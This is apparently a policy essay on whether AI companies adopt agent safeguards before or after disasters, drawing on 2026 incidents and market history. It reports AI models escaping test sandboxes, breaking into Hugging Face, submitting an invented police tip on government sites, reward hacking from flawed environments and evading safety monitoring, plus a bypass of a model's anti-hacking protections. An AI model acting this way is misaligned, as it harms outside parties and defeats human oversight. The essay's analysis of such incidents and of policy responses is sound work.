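Anthropic's August rules still allowed internet access when a test needed it, but within six weeks the company had tightened them further. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, described more cases in which Claude did things it should not have on real websites. In one kind of case, Claude submitted a sensitive form, which *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) describes as an invented tip to the police. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified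 each agency and briefed the White House.

The company judged that these cases had minimal effects and were much less severe than the earlier incidents. Rijo reports that it nevertheless cut off web access in all its internal tests. This was its strictest control on internet access. The summer's events had probably made it less willing to accept harm, and the involvement of government websites may have made another mistake more politically damaging.

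Customers use agents on the live internet, so tests run under the cut-off may not show how an agent will behave there. Anthropic itself had called in July for a wider discussion of how to weigh realism against risk. The cut-off also covers only the company's own tests, so it does not settle what outside testers should do when a task requires a connection.

### Anthropic's security drive in April

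Anthropic began strengthening its defences well before OpenAI's disclosure. In early April 2026 its security team began a company-wide drive that took priority over other work, including research. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams paused most new features. The company set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and gave fewer people and programs standing access to sensitive systems. Teams had to meet set criteria before returning to their old jobs, and most had done so by early summer.

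In the same month, Anthropic began a roughly month-long freeze on all changes to its main training environments, the exercises in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. Staff had been producing new environments faster than they could check them, and some of the environments rewarded models for cheating. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and returned them to use only after they were repaired.

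The drive is evidence of voluntary action before a disaster, and it took a good deal of engineering time. Anthropic's internal use of agents had outgrown its older monitoring methods, and the company expected its newest model to attract capable attackers. No law required the drive, and no outside failure is known to have prompted it. The January incident had already happened, although nobody at Anthropic knew that yet, so the drive does not quite have a negative lag.

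But the failures occurred in an area the drive did not cover. "What this work missed was evaluations," the company wrote in August, especially those run by third parties. Ignorance of the general danger probably does not explain the omission. On 10 April, Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) had reported, citing Anthropic's safety report, that a Claude model told to try to escape a closed test had succeeded and reached the internet. Anthropic later used its models to look for weaknesses in its own closed systems, but did not do the same for tests built by another firm. An exercise full of invented companies can look harmless, which its July report suggests is one reason.

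The freeze may have prevented worse incidents. Anthropic tested this idea by training a model on 80 environments it knew rewarded cheating. In simulations, the resulting model attacked systems outside its test and tried to evade safety monitoring. The model before that training did not behave as badly, and neither did several of the company's public models.

The experiment supports the claim that flawed environments can make a model dangerous. It is weaker evidence of how much the freeze achieved, because the model was trained only on flawed environments, while the ordinary mix before the freeze was mostly sound. Anthropic also admits that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings, so some flawed environments stayed in use. Without a version of its models trained on the unrepaired mix, any estimate of the freeze's benefit is a guess.

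### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Some employees of AI companies wanted controls that no company could adopt alone. By the end of August, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The first 1,134 signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A day after publication, 1,224 people had signed and OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter, according to the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

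The letter argued that no company or country can slow down alone. Its signatories were describing a problem they face themselves, which Kunreuther and Heal call interdependent security. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter did not call for a stop or a pause. The companies gave up little by signing, since the letter committed them to nothing until governments had built the tools.

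The letter was about AI that automates AI research, not the safety of hacking tests, so it was not simply a response to the summer's incidents. On 4 June, nearly seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic had also called for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The incidents probably made it easier to gather support for an existing idea, much as the crash of 1987 did for trading halts.

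On 4 September the lead sponsors of three state laws on advanced AI wrote a letter calling on the companies to establish a mutually agreed framework for pacing immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). The employees' letter had asked the government to act, and neither letter was binding.

### Official responses to December 2026

In Congress, the Hugging Face breach led to a bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. If passed, it would require companies to keep the ability to suspend or slow down their models, Forkast News reported. That ability would have helped only after somebody noticed the problem, and OpenAI did not notice until six days after the breach ended. A White House deadline for a framework on AI passed on 1 August with nothing published.

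The response with the most legal force came from the FTC, which had brought the case against Nomad. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic as part of an inquiry begun that summer, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

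Unlike the letters, a subpoena legally requires the companies to respond, but they only have to provide information, not adopt a safeguard. The FTC is using its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices, so its strongest case would probably be against a company that had promised customers more safety than it delivered. Such a case could give companies a reason to promise less, and it may take years, as Nomad's did.

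On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

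Of the measures in these official responses, the promise to share alerts best fits what went wrong in July. Anthropic found its incidents because OpenAI had published, and AISI's incident began while Anthropic's findings were still private. An alert shared on 23 July could have reached AISI two days before its agents started to misbehave. However, the Paris Call sets no deadline for sending alerts, so a company can wait until its own investigation is complete.

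By early December 2026, none of these measures had made it mandatory to isolate or monitor an agent during a test, and California's existing law still let companies choose their own safeguards.

### The dates for each control

If an organisation has not published the date it adopted a control, the table gives the date by which it reported having done so.

| Control | Hazard publicly known | Failure | Adopted | Binding | Lag |
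|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate test and live databases (Replit) | Long before 2025 | About 18 July 2025 | From 20 July 2025 | No | About +2 days |
| Delay on deletions by programs (Railway) | By July 2025 | 24 April 2026 (PocketOS) | Within days | No | A few days |
| Repairs to an internal service (OpenAI) | By April 2026 | 11 to 13 July 2026 | 5 to 6 July 2026 | No | −5 days, but too narrow |
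| Strict controls on research systems (OpenAI) | By April 2026 | 11 to 13 July 2026 | 20 to 21 July 2026 | No | About +1 week |
| Security drive and training freeze (Anthropic) | By April 2026 | January 2026, found in August | April 2026 | No | About +3 months, but before the failure was known, and evaluations were left out |
| Real-time blocking in hacking tests (Anthropic) | By April 2026 | January 2026, found in August | By 31 August 2026 | No | Up to +8 months, but under 6 weeks from the first discovery in July |
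| Rules for outside testers (Anthropic) | By April 2026 | January 2026, found in August | By 31 August 2026 | Condition set by Anthropic | Up to +8 months |
| Real-time monitoring and finer network controls (AISI) | By April 2026 | 25 to 28 July 2026 | In progress on 4 August 2026 | No | More than +1 week |
| No web access in internal tests (Anthropic) | By April 2026 | Dates not published | By 10 October 2026 | No | Unknown |
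| Shared alerts about serious incidents (Paris Call) | By April 2026 | July 2026 | Promised on 9 November 2026 | No | +4 months to the promise |
| Ability to suspend a model (AI Kill Switch Act) | By April 2026 | 11 to 13 July 2026 | Proposed only | No | No end date yet |

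## Does the market record predict what AI companies will do?

The argument that AI companies will act too late makes four claims:

1. In these markets, most firms adopted a safety control only after somebody had suffered a large loss.
2. The causes of that delay also affect the companies that make and use AI agents.
3. Agent safeguards will therefore come late, or cover only part of the danger, for as long as they stay voluntary.
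4. The first AI disaster may do so much harm that learning from it comes too late.

### Did controls follow losses?

Schneier on Security's *Robots Are Already Killing People* (2023) says that regulation has historically come only after major disasters. The three markets mostly fit that claim if it refers to general adoption. Market-wide trading halts, Japan's custody rules and the wide use of proof of reserves all followed large losses. But some companies acted earlier. Kraken had its reserves checked eight years before FTX failed, and Binance set up its loss fund ten months before hackers took 7,000 bitcoins.

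The best objection is that researchers study these markets because they had disasters, so the record can't show how often firms in general act early. A weaker version of the argument about AI still holds, because it requires only that early voluntary action is unreliable.

Records suggest that AI incidents often lead to no new controls. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) examined 1,060 incidents and found changes to the AI system's design after 112 of them (about 11%) and changes to laws or organisations' policies after 79 (about 7%). The policy figure overstates the number of safety controls, since it includes TikTok adding a Dutch version of its privacy policy. Some design changes may be missing from the count, because a company can fix a system without announcing it.

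### Do the causes of delay carry over to AI?

In the economic models, firms hold back on safety because their rivals go unprotected, because precautions slow them down in a race, or because outsiders bear part of the harm. AI developers face all three pressures. Four developers have weakened their pledges to pause, and Anthropic cited competition when it did so. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds that rivals can benefit from a company's safety research without paying for it, and that founders in a young industry tend to be overconfident. He reasons mainly from economic theory and works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance.

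The best reason to expect AI companies to do better is that there are few of them. Three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body modelled on the organisation that oversees American brokers, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). By the end of that month six companies, including these three, had signed a White House "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which covers independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

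Commentators disagree about how much such promises are worth. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the commitment a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves questions unanswered. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace…*, concludes from financial history that self-regulatory bodies can play only a narrow role.

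The evidence from other industries favours Steele. Nuclear operators could not get a satisfactory response from the Peach Bottom plant until the government's regulator shut it, and outside checks of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had no detectable effect on accidents or emissions. FINRA, the brokers' organisation, also has legal force behind it, because brokers who deal with the public generally have to join and the SEC supervises it. *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI version of FINRA that would be voluntary until its safety assessments proved reliable. Until then it would lack legal force, which the record suggests matters most.

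Having few developers also helps less with agents than with models, because each business decides what its agents may access. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which only one in five businesses had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. In a separate survey, nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, believed their customers managed AI risk adequately.

### How AI agents compare with the three markets

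| | Stock exchanges | Crypto exchanges | Bridges | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the loss | Investors and brokers | Customers, unless the exchange can repay them | Users, and lenders that accept the tokens | Customers, and outsiders such as Hugging Face |
| When people notice | At once | Usually within days | Within hours or days | Sometimes after months |
| Whether anyone can reverse it | Exchanges can cancel some trades | Rarely, unless somebody freezes the tokens | Rarely, unless somebody freezes the tokens | Often for deleted data, but not for copied model weights |
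| Who must agree on a control | A few exchanges and regulators | Many competing exchanges | Each bridge's operators, or a few suppliers | A few developers for models, but every business for permissions |
| How fast officials acted | 35 days for the halts of 2010 | 3 days for an order to Coincheck, 27 months for Japan's first law | 40 months for the FTC's settlement with Nomad | Days for export controls in June 2026, over three years for EU rules on high-risk uses |

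Exchanges undid much of the damage of May 2010 by cancelling more than 20,000 trades. Some agent failures can also be reversed, and both Jason Lemkin and PocketOS recovered their deleted data. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can't be reversed because anyone who copies the file can run the model and make more copies. Stablecoin issuers can sometimes freeze stolen tokens, but nobody can freeze a copied file, so a safeguard against this theft works only if a company adopts it beforehand.

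AI companies may also take longer to notice a failure, which would delay their response even if managers were willing to act. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident.

Officials can move quickly when they already have the power to act. In early June 2026 President Trump issued an order on AI and cyberattacks that stated it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Later that week, Kahn and Forlini report, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models because Amazon had found a way around Fable's protections against hacking. Anthropic had to disable both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls two weeks later, after the company strengthened the protections. No disaster had occurred, so this case counts against the view that governments act only after one.

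These differences suggest that some safeguards will arrive much sooner than others, so partial adoption is a safer prediction than late adoption. Developers can change the controls on their own tests within days of noticing a failure, as they did in July. Safeguards that thousands of businesses must each switch on will probably spread slowly. Protection for outsiders may take longest, since neither the developer nor its customer bears the whole loss.

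### Whether buyers' demand makes safeguards pay

An optimist can accept that firms delay and still expect agent safeguards early, because businesses will not buy agents they cannot trust. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because of possible errors and malfunctions. After the Hugging Face breach, the security researcher Jake Williams said he suspected a control failure at OpenAI and asked why, if he was right, any business would trust the company with sensitive data again. Customers can punish a supplier by leaving, as KelpDAO did when it moved its bridge to a competitor.

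Trout argues that pressure from buyers works better for accidents that hurt the buyers themselves than for those that hurt others. Hugging Face, for example, was not a buyer in the test that led to its breach. Buyers also need to be able to compare safeguards, but the makers of 30 leading agents had published nothing for more than half of the safety entries in the 2025 index. Demand from buyers is therefore more likely to prevent deleted databases than attacks on other companies. Even with databases it worked slowly, since Railway added its delay only after a customer had lost data.

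### Whether the first disaster would be too costly

Trout and colleagues estimate that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if insurers suddenly withdrew cover. They note that the collapse of terrorism insurance after the attacks of 11 September 2001 halted construction projects and grounded aircraft. Their estimate is a worst case, but it shows how a loss can spread far beyond its first victims, as the strain on clearing houses nearly did in 1987.

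Failures come in many sizes, so people will probably see smaller ones first. The incidents of July 2026 did little reported lasting harm, yet companies changed their controls. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues against building superintelligence. Its companion page, *Will there be warning shots?*, argues that the most capable systems would be an exception, because an AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy first attempt that people could stop. No market record can test that claim, because it concerns a system unlike any that has failed so far.

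The page also compares AI companies unfavourably with NASA, whose engineers traced the probable causes of the *Apollo 1* fire and rebuilt the spacecraft. According to the page, AI companies respond to strange behaviour by retraining the model without finding out what went wrong inside it. The investigations of 2026 are partial counterexamples. OpenAI reconstructed, almost day by day, how its agents escaped, which helped it improve its containment. It was harder to explain why a model chose to do harm, and Anthropic had to correct its first account within weeks.

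### Do warning shots bring action?

A "warning shot" is a harmful but limited AI incident that alerts people to a larger danger. Several experts saw the Hugging Face breach as one. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Kahn and Forlini that it should be a wake-up call, and Connor Leahy of the campaign group Control AI said people he had spoken to in Washington were alarmed. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge doubted that the breach alone would lead to regulation, but thought regulation was more likely because the breach came only months after Mythos's ability to find security flaws had alarmed officials.

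Even before these incidents, Matthew Barnett expected substantial AI regulation to come by default. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), he cited President Biden's new executive order on AI safety as evidence. President Trump later rescinded that order.

On the other side, Elmore (2025) argues in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* that people learn from a disaster only if they already understand what it would mean. She imagines an AI that kills several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty update, and relatives suspect murder. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has moved on. Below the essay, a reader quotes a comment by the writer Gwern that people can always dismiss a near miss because, by definition, nothing very bad happened.

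*Warning shots for AI existential risk* raises similar doubts and sets out eight criteria for an effective warning shot. The event has to be likely, early enough, visceral, sudden and unexpected. People must also attribute it to AI and turn against further AI development, and a suitable policy must be ready. The essay points out that Covid-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, yet governments have since done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic. It also compares two cyberattacks. An attack on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 cut off about 230,000 people for a few hours and drew little attention abroad, while the Colonial Pipeline attack of 2021 led to petrol queues in the United States and White House involvement.

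The Hugging Face breach meets some of these criteria. It was sudden, and OpenAI removed any doubt about the cause five days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. But it injured nobody, disrupted little of daily life, and did not turn everyone against AI development. An essay in Lawfare criticized OpenAI's apology for also advertising how capable its models were.

So far the evidence supports the sceptics more on laws than on companies. Developers changed their controls within days, but more than four months after the breach no new American law required an agent safeguard. That is still early, since Japan took 27 months to legislate after the Mt. Gox collapse. The companies that moved fastest already understood the hazard and controlled the systems involved, which fits Elmore's point about preparation.

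Another essay, *Warning shots*, argues that governments do not need a catastrophe before they act on AI, because advanced AI threatens politicians themselves, as a rival power would. It adds that governments grasped the danger of nuclear weapons before any had exploded. That early understanding did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from building tens of thousands of these weapons. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a Gallup poll of October 2025 found that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. This suggests that a lack of public support is not the main obstacle either.

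### Safe defaults and agreed thresholds

A supplier that makes the safe option the default can protect customers who never look at their settings. Bridges are evidence that settings matter, since nearly half of LayerZero's active application contracts relied on a single verifier when they could have required more. Replit now gives every customer separate test and live databases automatically. The main objection is that customers can switch off a default, as LayerZero says KelpDAO did. A supplier can refuse to support the riskiest settings, but it may then lose business to a competitor that allows them.

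Companies or governments can also agree in advance on a threshold that triggers action. In March 2020, falls of 7% in a share index halted American share trading four times, so nobody had to make that decision in a panic. A threshold for AI may be harder to apply, because experts may disagree about whether a model has become dangerous, while everyone can see a share index.

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) proposes criteria for when an AI incident needs an international response and tests them on ten cases. The criteria would escalate a network of more than 280 websites that planted Kremlin propaganda in AI training data, but discard reports of military targeting systems as out of scope. Performance on known cases is weak evidence of how the criteria would handle the next one. A company can also rewrite a threshold it set for itself, as happened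 with the pledges to pause.

### Reporting near misses

The best evidence for reporting near misses comes from aviation. American airlines became safer after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those in which it was unclear. Trout and colleagues recommend a voluntary, anonymous database of AI incidents, modelled on NASA's aviation reporting system, and compulsory disclosure of severe incidents.

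*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the state laws on AI may not have covered even the Hugging Face breach. California, New York and Illinois require developers to report four kinds of incident. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury, and the fourth is a narrowly defined kind of deception by a model. To know whether it had to report, a company would first have to decide whether the model had deceived it and how much that raised the risk of catastrophe, questions that a report is meant to help answer.

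Voluntary disclosure also leaves gaps. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, complained that OpenAI had not released the logs he requested and called its response insufficient.

The main objection to compulsory reporting is that it can penalise companies for assessing risks. If only a risk assessment triggers the duty to report, a company can avoid reporting by assessing less. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring a minimum standard of assessment and letting companies combine and anonymise their reports. The totals could still be misread. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) warns that rising counts may make people think AI is becoming more hazardous when it is only becoming more common.

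### Liability and insurance

Making firms pay for harm can work if they have the money. Small oil and gas drillers in Texas improved their environmental record after the state required them to insure against damage they could not afford to pay for. Courts and tribunals can already hold a business responsible for its AI system. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) cites Air Canada, which had to compensate a passenger after its chatbot invented a refund policy.

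The main objection to relying on liability is that a disaster could cost more than any company can pay. Lawmakers faced this problem with nuclear power. The American law of 1957 capped liability for an accident at the most insurance the industry could get, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025). European operators work under the Paris Convention, whose layers of private, national and international cover total at least €1.5 billion, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026). Trout and colleagues consider a disaster with $100 billion of direct damage, which is far more than that. Capping liability makes an industry insurable but weakens the incentive to prevent the largest disasters.

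Insurers see claims from many firms, so they can reduce harm as well as pay for it. In the Closed Claims Project, American anaesthetists used pooled malpractice records to develop better practices, and Trout and colleagues credit this work with helping to cut deaths sharply. They propose a similar system for AI agents, in which tests of each agent's performance would help set premiums.

But American insurers are mostly reducing their coverage of AI. In July 2026 more of them were asking state regulators for permission to use three standard exclusions for generative AI, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). By November exclusions were becoming more common in general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). In contrast, some British insurers have begun to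 state explicitly that they cover AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

Insurers' retreat is understandable. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an AI agent can finish alone doubles about every four months, so past claims are a poor guide to future ones. A fault at one of the three main model providers could also bring claims from thousands of customers at once.

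Insurance can also make firms less careful, because somebody else pays. Trout acknowledges that some insurers have charged too little to win customers, or encouraged firms to complete checklists rather than reduce risk. He therefore prefers a narrow mandate requiring a few major developers to insure each other against catastrophes. Each would have a financial reason to inspect the others, as nuclear operators do.

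### Mandates and the risk of fixing the wrong control

Japan provides the best evidence for mandates. After Mt. Gox collapsed, it required crypto exchanges to keep customers' assets separate from the exchanges' own. That rule helped customers of FTX's Japanese subsidiary withdraw their property two years before the main exchange's customers received their first payments.

The main objection is that lawmakers who act early may require the wrong control. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argued that early proposals to license powerful models could concentrate power without making people safer. Events in summer 2026 give the objection some support. In June American officials concentrated on models that companies were selling or about to release, and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 Sol. The company released it widely on 9 July after talks about its safeguards. Two days later, agents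 in an internal test, running on that model and an unreleased one, began breaking into Hugging Face. Peter Wallich, formerly of the UK AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that most existing AI rules do not cover such internal use.

A safeguard can even hinder defence. During the attack, Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model because restrictions on leading American models prevented them from analysing the malicious code. The American models' makers had adopted those restrictions voluntarily, but a law requiring them would have made the problem harder to fix.

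The objection is weaker against controls that limit damage whatever its cause. Ronin adopted a withdrawal limit after thieves stole the keys to its bridge, and two years later the limit reduced the losses from a faulty upgrade. Similar controls for AI agents include isolation by default, narrow permissions and a tested way to stop them. Lawmakers could require these without predicting how the next agent will fail, though they would still have to decide which agents need them and how much useful work to give up.
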